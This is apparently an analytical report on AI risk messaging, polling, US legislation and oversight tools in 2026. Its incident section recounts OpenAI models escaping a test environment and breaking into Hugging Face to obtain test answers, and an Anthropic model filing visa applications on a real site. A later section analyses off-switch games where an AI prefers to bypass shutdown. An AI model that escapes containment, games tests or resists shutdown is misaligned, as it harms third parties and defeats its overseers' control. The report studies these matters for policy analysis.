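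Someone worried about loss of control would count the same result as a failure. The reassurance also relies on the common mistake of thinking that only a conscious AI could be dangerous. One tested message was that humans are needed to interpret AI's results and put them to use. That reasonably described much of the AI in use when the fieldwork began in 2022, but it doesn't describe a 2026 model that works for hours with little supervision.

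The survey experiments, with 7,867 people, changed beliefs modestly, mostly by 2% to 7%. A message comparing AI to an echo of society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by only 1.75%, compared with people who read no message. Agreement rose by 6.5% when the message also mentioned that powerful people control AI, so giving people someone to blame seems to have helped.

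The institute also recommends concrete examples from policing, health care and child welfare. These examples moved conversations away from extinction and towards preventing harm, but the evidence comes from six focus groups of six people each. The surveys also asked about support for policies, but the published findings are about what people understood.

### From worry to a signature

Jobs were the most compelling theme in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, so a warning about jobs should make people readier to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in a preregistered study. Some participants read a fictional politician's statement about AI and automation, and others read none. The pessimistic version warned of job losses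 and promised to protect workers, the optimistic version promised new jobs and support for technology, and the balanced version combined elements of both.

All of them then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
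|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement made people more worried about jobs and more supportive of government action, but had little if any effect on their willingness to sign. The estimated increase was 0.8 points, and the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 3.

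Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. The optimistic and balanced statements did reduce it, but the pessimistic one did not, and among people over 65 it raised willingness to sign by nearly 7 points. Older people were also the most responsive to messages about jobs in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, so the pattern may be real. But Battiston and colleagues looked at many subgroups, and a few would stand out by chance.

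Participants' stated willingness to sign a petition was a poor guide to whether they signed it. About 43% said they would, but only around 3% did. Some had probably lost interest by the time they saw the link, which the polling company allowed only at the end of the survey. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether any statement increased signing.

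*When Fear Backfires* describes a similar gap. Frightened participants said they wanted to share more posts about a threat, but they wrote fewer words about it and finished sooner. If that is typical, surveys that ask people what they intend to do could make frightening messages seem more effective than they are.

The effects also seem to have been brief. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy preferences. A single statement is much less exposure than a campaign that lasts for years, and Donald Trump's election victory had given Americans other things to think about. But campaigners who measure opinion right after showing people a video are probably measuring its effect at its peak.

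The experiment is also a problem for the self-reference explanation. The pessimistic statement made people much more likely to mention job losses, but no more likely to think they would lose their own job. They seem to have been worried about society rather than themselves. A more personal message might work differently. Battiston and colleagues cite another study in which workers became more supportive of restrictions after watching videos of AI doing their main task.

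### Comparing the tests

The tests disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly measure different outcomes.

| Test | Worry or perceived risk | Support for policies | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Only a ranking of which messages people thought would make them act |
| Ward and colleagues | Slightly higher after a story about one victim | Not measured | Not measured |
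| Roniger | Highest after the frightening article | Higher after all three articles | Slightly stronger intentions to read or talk about the risk |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Catastrophe seemed more possible, with no loss of concern about present harms | No result in the main article | No result in the main article |
| FrameWorks Institute | Less fear of a takeover, more awareness of bias | Asked, but no result in the published findings | Not measured |
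| Battiston and colleagues | More concern about job losses | Higher after the pessimistic statement | No clear rise in willingness to sign, and no measure of who signed |

People find present harms from AI more believable than extinction, and they find messages about some of those harms more compelling. A message about almost any danger from AI, including extinction, slightly raises concern about that danger. So advocates have good reason to think that jobs and children are better opening subjects for a general audience, but no good evidence that mentioning extinction does harm.

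None of these tests compared what people did after a message about jobs with what they did after one about extinction. That would take a large study. If 3% of people sign a petition after one message and 4% after another, a researcher needs about 5,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Battiston and colleagues had enough participants in total, but they divided them into four groups and couldn't trace the signatures.

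None of these studies varied how concretely a message described loss of control while keeping everything else the same. Trippenbach and colleagues compared different dangers, which also differ in how likely people think they are and whom they would hurt. Ward and colleagues compared concrete and statistical versions of the same danger, but left out loss of control. The messages about extinction may therefore have done badly because they were abstract, in which case a more concrete version might do well. It is equally possible that people understood the messages and didn't believe them.

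Most of the messages were also very short, while advocates often have an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, notes that little research exists on how people respond to a full argument. People who go to a book talk about AI risk aren't typical, and comparing their views before and after can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the event. But a talk is much closer than a single sentence on a screen to what advocates do when they brief a politician.

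All six tests in the table took place before 2026, so participants who read about an AI that escaped human control had only films and laboratory experiments to compare it with.

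## What changed when a real incident and insiders' warnings arrived in 2026?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its AI models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had left off safeguards that would normally stop them. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated part of OpenAI's network, but they found a way onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them.

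Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police without knowing whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The models had taken thousands of separate actions over a weekend. They did limited damage, but Booth pointed out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

Some observers called this the first real case of loss of control. It fits the first half of the definition well, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the models to attack another company, but it fits the second half less well, because Hugging Face stopped the attack and OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model involved. There is also no sign that the models were seeking power or freedom. OpenAI thought they were "hyperfocused" on the test, which makes them more like Bostrom's paperclip maker than a film villain. Headlines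 such as Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) made the incident sound more like a rebellion.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the models could use it to download software. That makes the incident a failure of ordinary computer security. It can also be a loss of control, because weak security explains how the models got out but not why they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

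The incident was less of a surprise inside OpenAI. An anonymous employee told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while". For everyone else, it provided a precedent and a chain of events that a lay person could follow, both of which AI risk had lacked. It was still not very vivid, because nobody was hurt and there was nothing to photograph.

### Focus groups before and after

The incident gave one research firm a mostly unplanned chance to compare a real event with famous people's warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show their moment-to-moment reactions.

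Engagious expected to need to start with AI problems people already worried about, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then propose regulation. In the first round, it argued for worrying about catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, and Engagious then rewrote the script.

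| | First round, 28 and 29 July | Second round, 13 and 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | A simple account of the Hugging Face incident |
| Resemblance to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |
| Complaint about AI's effect on people | It makes them dumber | It is dehumanising |
| Reaction to catastrophic risk | Fairly convincing to liberals, unconvincing to conservatives | Plausible to both, and many people were horrified |

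Engagious called the effect of the new account "sizable" and concluded that catastrophic risks need a real example to seem plausible. That would complicate Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to talk about jobs and children, because the first script also began with such subjects and conservatives still didn't believe the part about catastrophe.

The conclusion may be right, but this is weak evidence for it. Focus groups are small, and Engagious published neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, so readers can't check what "sizable" means. Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, so the August groups might have been easier to persuade, or might have heard other AI news in the meantime. News of the incident is a less likely explanation, because most participants hadn't heard of it before the session.

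The bigger problem is that Engagious changed several parts of the script at once. Dropping the executives might have helped even if nothing had replaced them. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Admitting that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film might also have made some sceptics less resistant.

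A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of four scripts that include only the executives' warnings, only the incident, both or neither. If the incident raises the share who find catastrophe plausible from 40% to 50%, about 195 people per script, or 780 in total, would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The study would be affordable and would separate the effect of the incident from the effect of dropping the executives' warnings.

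Even that experiment wouldn't show that concreteness caused the effect, because a real incident is easier to picture than a forecast but is also evidence. Someone who becomes more worried on learning that models have escaped from a test may be updating a belief, as insurers may have done after September 2001. To isolate the effect of vividness, researchers would have to compare a detailed account of the incident with a dry one-sentence summary.

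In the second round, people brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make the danger seem like fiction, but they seem to have done little harm here, perhaps because the script also gave people a real case.

People who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, so this complaint didn't persuade them. They were also unimpressed by a script in favour of rapid AI development, and doubted its claims of miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

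In the first round, people supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- government testing of AI systems
- mandatory reporting of incidents
- a way to turn off AI in a crisis
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them properly. If this result holds for the wider public, an advocate who wants incident reporting doesn't first have to convince people that AI could kill them.

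### A one in ten chance

In September, AI risk got enormous attention without a new incident or a new description of the danger. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, said that AI could kill all humans. His own estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade, and he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. The SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) traces how these warnings spread through CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and many other outlets.

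A 10% chance within a decade is about as abstract as a warning can be. It comes with no story, no mechanism and no date. Spread evenly, it is a chance of about 1% a year:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

That is more than 4,000 times the annual chance that Chevalier gave for an asteroid devastating the United States. The two numbers rest on very different evidence, since astronomers can count asteroids, while Hubinger was reporting a personal judgement that other experts dispute. But if people respond to dangers mainly by picturing them, we wouldn't expect a bare percentage to spread so widely.

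Who gave the warnings probably mattered more than what they said. Coxon had given up a job, which is hard to dismiss as marketing. Hubinger still worked for the company he was describing, and employees rarely say in public that their employer has no plan to prevent a catastrophe. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and his fellow chief executives Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then endorsed the idea. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, and soon afterwards called such fears a hoax.

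The Hugging Face incident may also have made journalists and the public more willing to listen to the insiders' warnings. No one can test this now, because the warnings came only seven weeks after the disclosure.

The warnings seem to have reached more people than the incident had by August. In Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 69% of Americans said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Most participants in Engagious' second round, held about three to four weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, had never heard of the incident. The comparison is rough because the first result comes from a national poll and the second from a few focus groups, and people may exaggerate how closely they follow the news.

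### Did people become more worried?

Polls don't clearly show that fear of extinction rose sharply. SmarterArticles concludes that it did by comparing two polls, but their answer options differed. In October 2025, before the incident, YouGov asked 1,770 Americans how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. In mid-September 2026, Public First asked 2,064 Americans a similar question for Politico, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk: 17% thought it almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

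A ten-point difference is too large to be sampling error in samples this size, but the wording of the questions could easily explain it. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction would probably tell YouGov that it was unlikely and tell Public First that the risk was at least moderate. The comparison even reverses if only "almost certain" and "significant" count, since Politico's figure is then 37%, well below YouGov's 53%.

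The other September polls also used different questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

| Poll | Date | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, for Yahoo News | October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
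| Public First, for Politico | September 2026 | Size of the risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS News | September 2026 | Worry that AI will harm people on its own | Most worried |
| Ipsos, for Reuters | September 2026 | Whether companies have done enough to prevent serious harm | 73% said they had not |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

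The two 73% figures are unrelated. Being concerned about a threat to human survival is also much weaker than expecting it, since people can reasonably be concerned about something they think is unlikely.

Questions that pollsters repeat in the same words are a better guide to change, and the answers to these barely changed. Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. That was the highest level since Ipsos began asking in March, but the three-point rise is within the polls' margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Neither question is about extinction, so fear of extinction could have risen without affecting the answers, but there is no good evidence that it did.

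The incident also didn't make autonomous AI the public's main fear. Ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, people in the Quinnipiac poll still worried more about misuse than about autonomous agents, by 52% to 33%. We don't know how they would have answered in June, but if the incident changed many minds, concern about autonomous agents must have been very low before it.

YouGov's result seems to conflict with another idea, that extinction messages do badly because people think extinction is unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their message test in October 2025, the same month a majority told YouGov that AI would probably destroy humanity. Either people believed this and still found the messages uncompelling, or they agreed with the pollster without believing it very strongly. The second seems more likely, because 85% of people in the YouGov survey who had used chatbots found them at least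 somewhat helpful, and it would be strange to think that AI will probably kill everyone and carry on as normal.

### Priorities and votes

SmarterArticles claims that people became more worried but didn't change their behaviour. It cites a February 2026 protest in London that about 300 people attended and a March Gallup survey that left AI off its list of worries. Both came before the incident and the resignations, so they provide a baseline but can't show how people responded.

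Economic concerns stayed at the top in later polls, which are more informative. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), published on election day, 3 November, about 40% of voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 30% chose the state of democracy. That leaves around 30% for everything else, including health care, immigration and AI. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports Gallup's ranking from a few days earlier, with the economy, health care and the war with Iran at the top.

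AI may still have risen from a low base, but the 6% in spring and the 35% of adults in October don't show a trend, because the 6% was congressional staffers' guess about voters and the 35% came from adults answering about themselves.

Senator Bernie Sanders said AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide, but he was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence and so had reason to see it that way. Voters who cared about AI would also have had trouble showing it through their choice of party. In a July Pew Research Center survey, just before the incident, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but there is no good reason to attribute that to AI.

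Donations are harder to track because nonprofits usually publish their accounts long after the money arrives. It will probably be well into 2027 before anyone can tell whether gifts to AI safety groups rose after July.

### Many bills and no federal law

Members of Congress reacted much faster than the public. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous AI models, as Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). The bill, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would also require companies to report incidents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*. Two days is too short to write such a bill from scratch, so the incident helped people who already had a proposal, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

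September was busier still:

- On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, five days before Coxon resigned.
- On 10 September, news broke that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill.
- By 11 September, senators from both parties had demanded information from OpenAI about the attack, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).
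- On 15 September, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with the Klobuchar talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive. If so, an insider's warning did more to start these negotiations than the hacking did. The sources were anonymous and may have been simplifying, since senators were unlikely to have forgotten an attack that had been in the news all summer.

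None of this led quickly to a vote. Stanciuc reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) that there was no timetable for one. By 16 September, the window to act before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026). Two weeks later the bipartisan talks had stalled, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

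The approaching election was one obstacle, and Trump's opposition to regulation was another. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited that continued opposition along with a lack of consensus. The companies' position is less clear, because a company can sincerely want rules and still fight over what they contain. On 10 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, including independent assessments and tests before release, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

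Before July, while the danger was still largely hypothetical, California and New York had both passed laws on reporting AI incidents. But the laws cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said on X that the legislature's original version would have required disclosure, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it. Bores was defending his own bill, but his account fits the part that organised interests played in ozone and climate policy.

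In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice version failed to load. Nobody processed them, and the episode was more comic than frightening. Despite the White House's opposition to regulation, its new AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for it. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Both measures are weaker than a statute, but they are more than the government had before.

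Political effort clearly increased, and legislators seem to have been responding directly to the events and the insiders rather than to growing public worry. Most Americans already told pollsters they were worried in 2025, when Congress was doing much less. The House bill appeared two days after the disclosure, and weeks later most people in the focus groups still hadn't heard of the incident. Legislators may have been somewhat confident, though, that the public would approve.

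By early December, Congress had passed none of these bills, but by the standards of earlier focusing events, it was too early to call this a failure. The oil-spill law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* grounding in March 1989 took about 17 months, and OpenAI's disclosure was less than five months old.

The next Congress could be different. Three House members, including Moran, are forming a caucus on AI safety, and Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January and argue that the rapid growth of AI demands action, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Thomas Massie, a departing Republican, doubts that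 Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it", because AI companies help fund campaigns. Trump could also veto a strict bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

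## How have advocates given the public and funders something specific to do about AI?

The House "kill switch" bill that followed the Hugging Face attack proposed a measure voters already supported. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch and 6% disagreed.

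The institute isn't neutral, because its sister organisation campaigns for AI policy. Agree-or-disagree questions also overstate support for almost any proposal, since people tend to agree with a statement when nobody mentions a drawback or an alternative.

The idea of a switch also seems to have added very little support. 84% agreed with a statement saying only that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and Congress should make sure someone addresses it, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The margin of error is about four points, so these two results and the one for the switch are practically the same.

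### What voters choose when there is an alternative

The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways. In five of the questions, it had people choose between oversight and a lighter approach, and in the other three it asked whether they supported a single proposal.

| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
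| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

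More people chose oversight than the alternative every time, but support for it varied by 19 points. Support was highest when the alternative was no regulation at all, which few people want. Wording that compared AI review with the review of new drugs, a familiar model, got about as much support as wording without the comparison.

Support for a ban depends just as much on the alternative. A temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory standards by 66% to 21%. A campaign that polls its ban only against no regulation will greatly overestimate how many people want it.

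A Verasight survey asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, and 43% chose the companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. This seems to contradict the results above, but people can want the government to set rules and still hold companies responsible for following them, as they do with car makers.

Opponents of regulation usually warn that it would let China overtake the United States. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April survey by the polling firm Change Research that mentioned this risk when questioning 2,702 registered voters. Most still preferred stricter rules. This is better evidence than the 86%, although it is easy to accept a loss that may never happen. Most voters in the firm's 2025 survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000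 voters in March which was the bigger risk, 43% said lightly regulated AI companies and 33% said strict rules that might help China.

Voters are much less sure about remedies that involve other countries. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI rules and 49% wanted it to act alone. This is awkward for anyone who thinks only an international agreement could prevent loss of control of AI.

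Popular support for AI rules also extends to competitive districts. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) found that 81% of likely voters in ten closely contested House districts preferred AI guardrails and 8% preferred no regulation. Participants in Engagious's focus groups also backed all six remedies they heard about, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

### What an off switch would have to do

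The survey didn't specify how the off switch would work. The institute describes three kinds of control:

- Governments could control access to the specialised chips that powerful AI needs, for example by licensing their use.
- Developers could cut off customers' access to a model or restrict what it can do.
- Someone could cut off a data centre's power or network connection.

Cutting the power to a building stops whatever is running there, but a model is a file, and people can copy files. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive, though running the model takes far more equipment. If someone steals or publishes the file, the developer can't switch off the other copies. Controls on chips might limit who can run them, but would probably take months to have much effect.

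Somebody also has to know when to use the switch. OpenAI deactivated the model involved in the Hugging Face attack only after the attack was over. A better switch would not have helped much without a better way to notice and trace the attack.

Once hospitals and banks rely on a model, using the switch to shut it down will hurt their patients and customers, so officials will hesitate unless the evidence is very good. A government could also misuse the switch against a company it dislikes. The US government has already ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable and Mythos models over their cybersecurity capabilities, as the blogger Andy Masley mentions.

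A capable AI might also try to stop people from switching it off. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this problem as a game between a robot and its owner. Suppose the robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The owner knows which it is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let the owner decide:

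act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switch itself off: 0

let the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by letting the owner decide, because the owner will switch it off if the action is bad. But this depends on the robot being unsure whether the action is good. If it is 99% sure, and thinks the owner makes the wrong decision one time in ten, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting only 8.9, so it would prefer to bypass the switch.

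The game also assumes the robot's goals match its owner's. A model that had learned the wrong goals in training would have much less reason to wait. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to influence whether anyone presses the button, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so.

The guarantee in the survey question would be difficult to provide, but a law could still require the easier parts, such as a tested procedure for cutting off access within minutes, and these would be worth having.

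### Turning a catastrophe into numbers

A law has to define a dangerous AI system in terms that a company's lawyers can apply. One approach is to count the computing used to train it. SB 53, the law on AI safety that California passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate the total before they start:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text in the training data

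6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion words or parts of words, would therefore be just over the threshold.

This rule can be applied without anyone agreeing on whether the model is dangerous, but it measures computing rather than danger. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, a company could match a model that had been right at the threshold with a ninth of the computing, and the rule would not cover the new model. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold.

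SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk by its results. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. Only certain causes count, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, so they need a written plan even for loss of control, which people struggle to picture.

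Anthropic used the same numbers very differently in a draft federal bill that Politico published in October 2026. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on that scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A judge in Washington would make the decision, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

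In California, the numbers determine what a company has to plan for. In Anthropic's draft, they determine what the government has to show before it can stop a company, which is much harder when the danger has no precedent. Suppose officials think a model has a 1% chance of escaping control and killing everyone. On average that is a loss of 80 million lives:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

If the judge read "imminent" as "likely and close", the government would lose this case, though it would win one against a model that was almost certain to injure 51 people next week. A legal test like this makes it easier for the government to act on dangers that officials can demonstrate, and loss of control is the hardest of the listed dangers to demonstrate in advance.

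Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Some critics also accused Anthropic of setting an acceptable body count, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). That complaint is weak, because any threshold sets one, including California's.

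There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a president who could block any model by calling it dangerous might use that power to punish a company or help its competitor. Congress could keep the judge but lower the standard of proof. For instance, it could let officials pause a release for 60 days on reasonable suspicion and require stronger evidence for a longer pause.

The draft would rely on independent evaluators, who would have to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay these evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have some reason to be lenient.

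Anthropic agreed to revise its leaked draft of an AI safety bill after safety advocates reacted angrily, though it said the draft contained "sensible policies", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would override some state AI laws. Barring states from regulating AI altogether was the least popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute's survey, with support from only 16% of voters.

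In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more tangible form of oversight. Outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops, according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. The public could tell if a company broke that promise, because checking whether an evaluator has a badge is easy. However, evaluators with this access could see a problem but would have no power to stop it.

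### Paying for something to be built

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, more than 1,200 AI company employees published a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, rather than asking it for rules (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Protesters had already made a specific demand that would need such tools. The campaign Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if every other major company credibly does the same. Sloan (2026) praised the demand's "elegance" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* and would not have joined a march against AI in general.

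The demand specifies who should promise what, but not how a pause would work. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* suggests that this vagueness helped, because the details are technical and supporters would probably disagree about them. About 200 people attended the campaign's March protest in San Francisco, compared with about 25 at earlier American AI safety protests.

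"Credibly" is the part that engineers would have to supply. A company that pauses needs to know that its rivals aren't secretly training a new model. One proposal is to build chips that keep a tamper-resistant record of their work, so that inspectors can check a random sample. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for forbidden training. If inspectors check 300 chips, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that broke the rules:

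1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The same 300 checks would work almost as well for a company with a million chips if it used 1% of them to cheat. So inspection could be quite cheap once the chips existed. The harder problems are knowing where all the chips are, stopping people from faking the records, and dealing with the millions of chips already in use. Reports by RAND and the Center for a New American Security in 2024 described possible designs, but turning a design into equipment that rival governments would trust would take much more work.

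The British government has put public money into two programmes aimed more directly at making AI safe.

| Programme | Money | Aim | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do in a particular setting | Mathematical tools and early prototypes |
| The Alignment Project, led by the AI Security Institute | £15 million at its launch in 2025, later about £27 million | Research on keeping AI systems controllable and true to their developers' intentions | About 60 projects funded in the first round |

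Safeguarded AI is the more ambitious design. An AI proposes an action, such as a plan for balancing an electricity grid, and a separate "gatekeeper" checks it. The check requires a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of what counts as safe. The gatekeeper allows the plan only if a proof shows that, according to the model, the chance of a blackout stays below an agreed limit.

A proof is easier to check than to find, so people could use a powerful AI without having to trust it. But the proof relies on a model of the grid, and if that model leaves out a way that power lines can fail, a plan could pass the check and still cause a blackout. Writing such a model is hard but plausible for a grid, and much harder for an AI that does general office work, because nobody can list everything that could go wrong.

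The Alignment Project funds many smaller projects in fields such as computer science, mathematics and economics, and gives some researchers free computing as well. Spreading money this way makes sense when nobody knows which approach will succeed, but it offers funders something less concrete than a spacecraft or a mosquito net. Neither programme has yet shown that a leading general-purpose model is safe.

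Together the two programmes have about £86 million to spend over several years. Jones's model usually recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, which for Britain would be about £30 billion a year. The programmes have also attracted allies rather than opponents. Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft have supported the Alignment Project. That fits the history of asteroid and missile defence, where governments found it easier to pay for projects than to restrict an industry.

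### A site, a bill and a vote

People can see a data centre from the road, unlike research on AI safety. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures about data centres on the ballot in 10 states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against data centres on 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

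Some of the measures set simple thresholds. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and five banned them outright. A Wisconsin community required voter approval for any development costing over $450 million. Some of the other measures were only advisory, so not all 40 results were bans.

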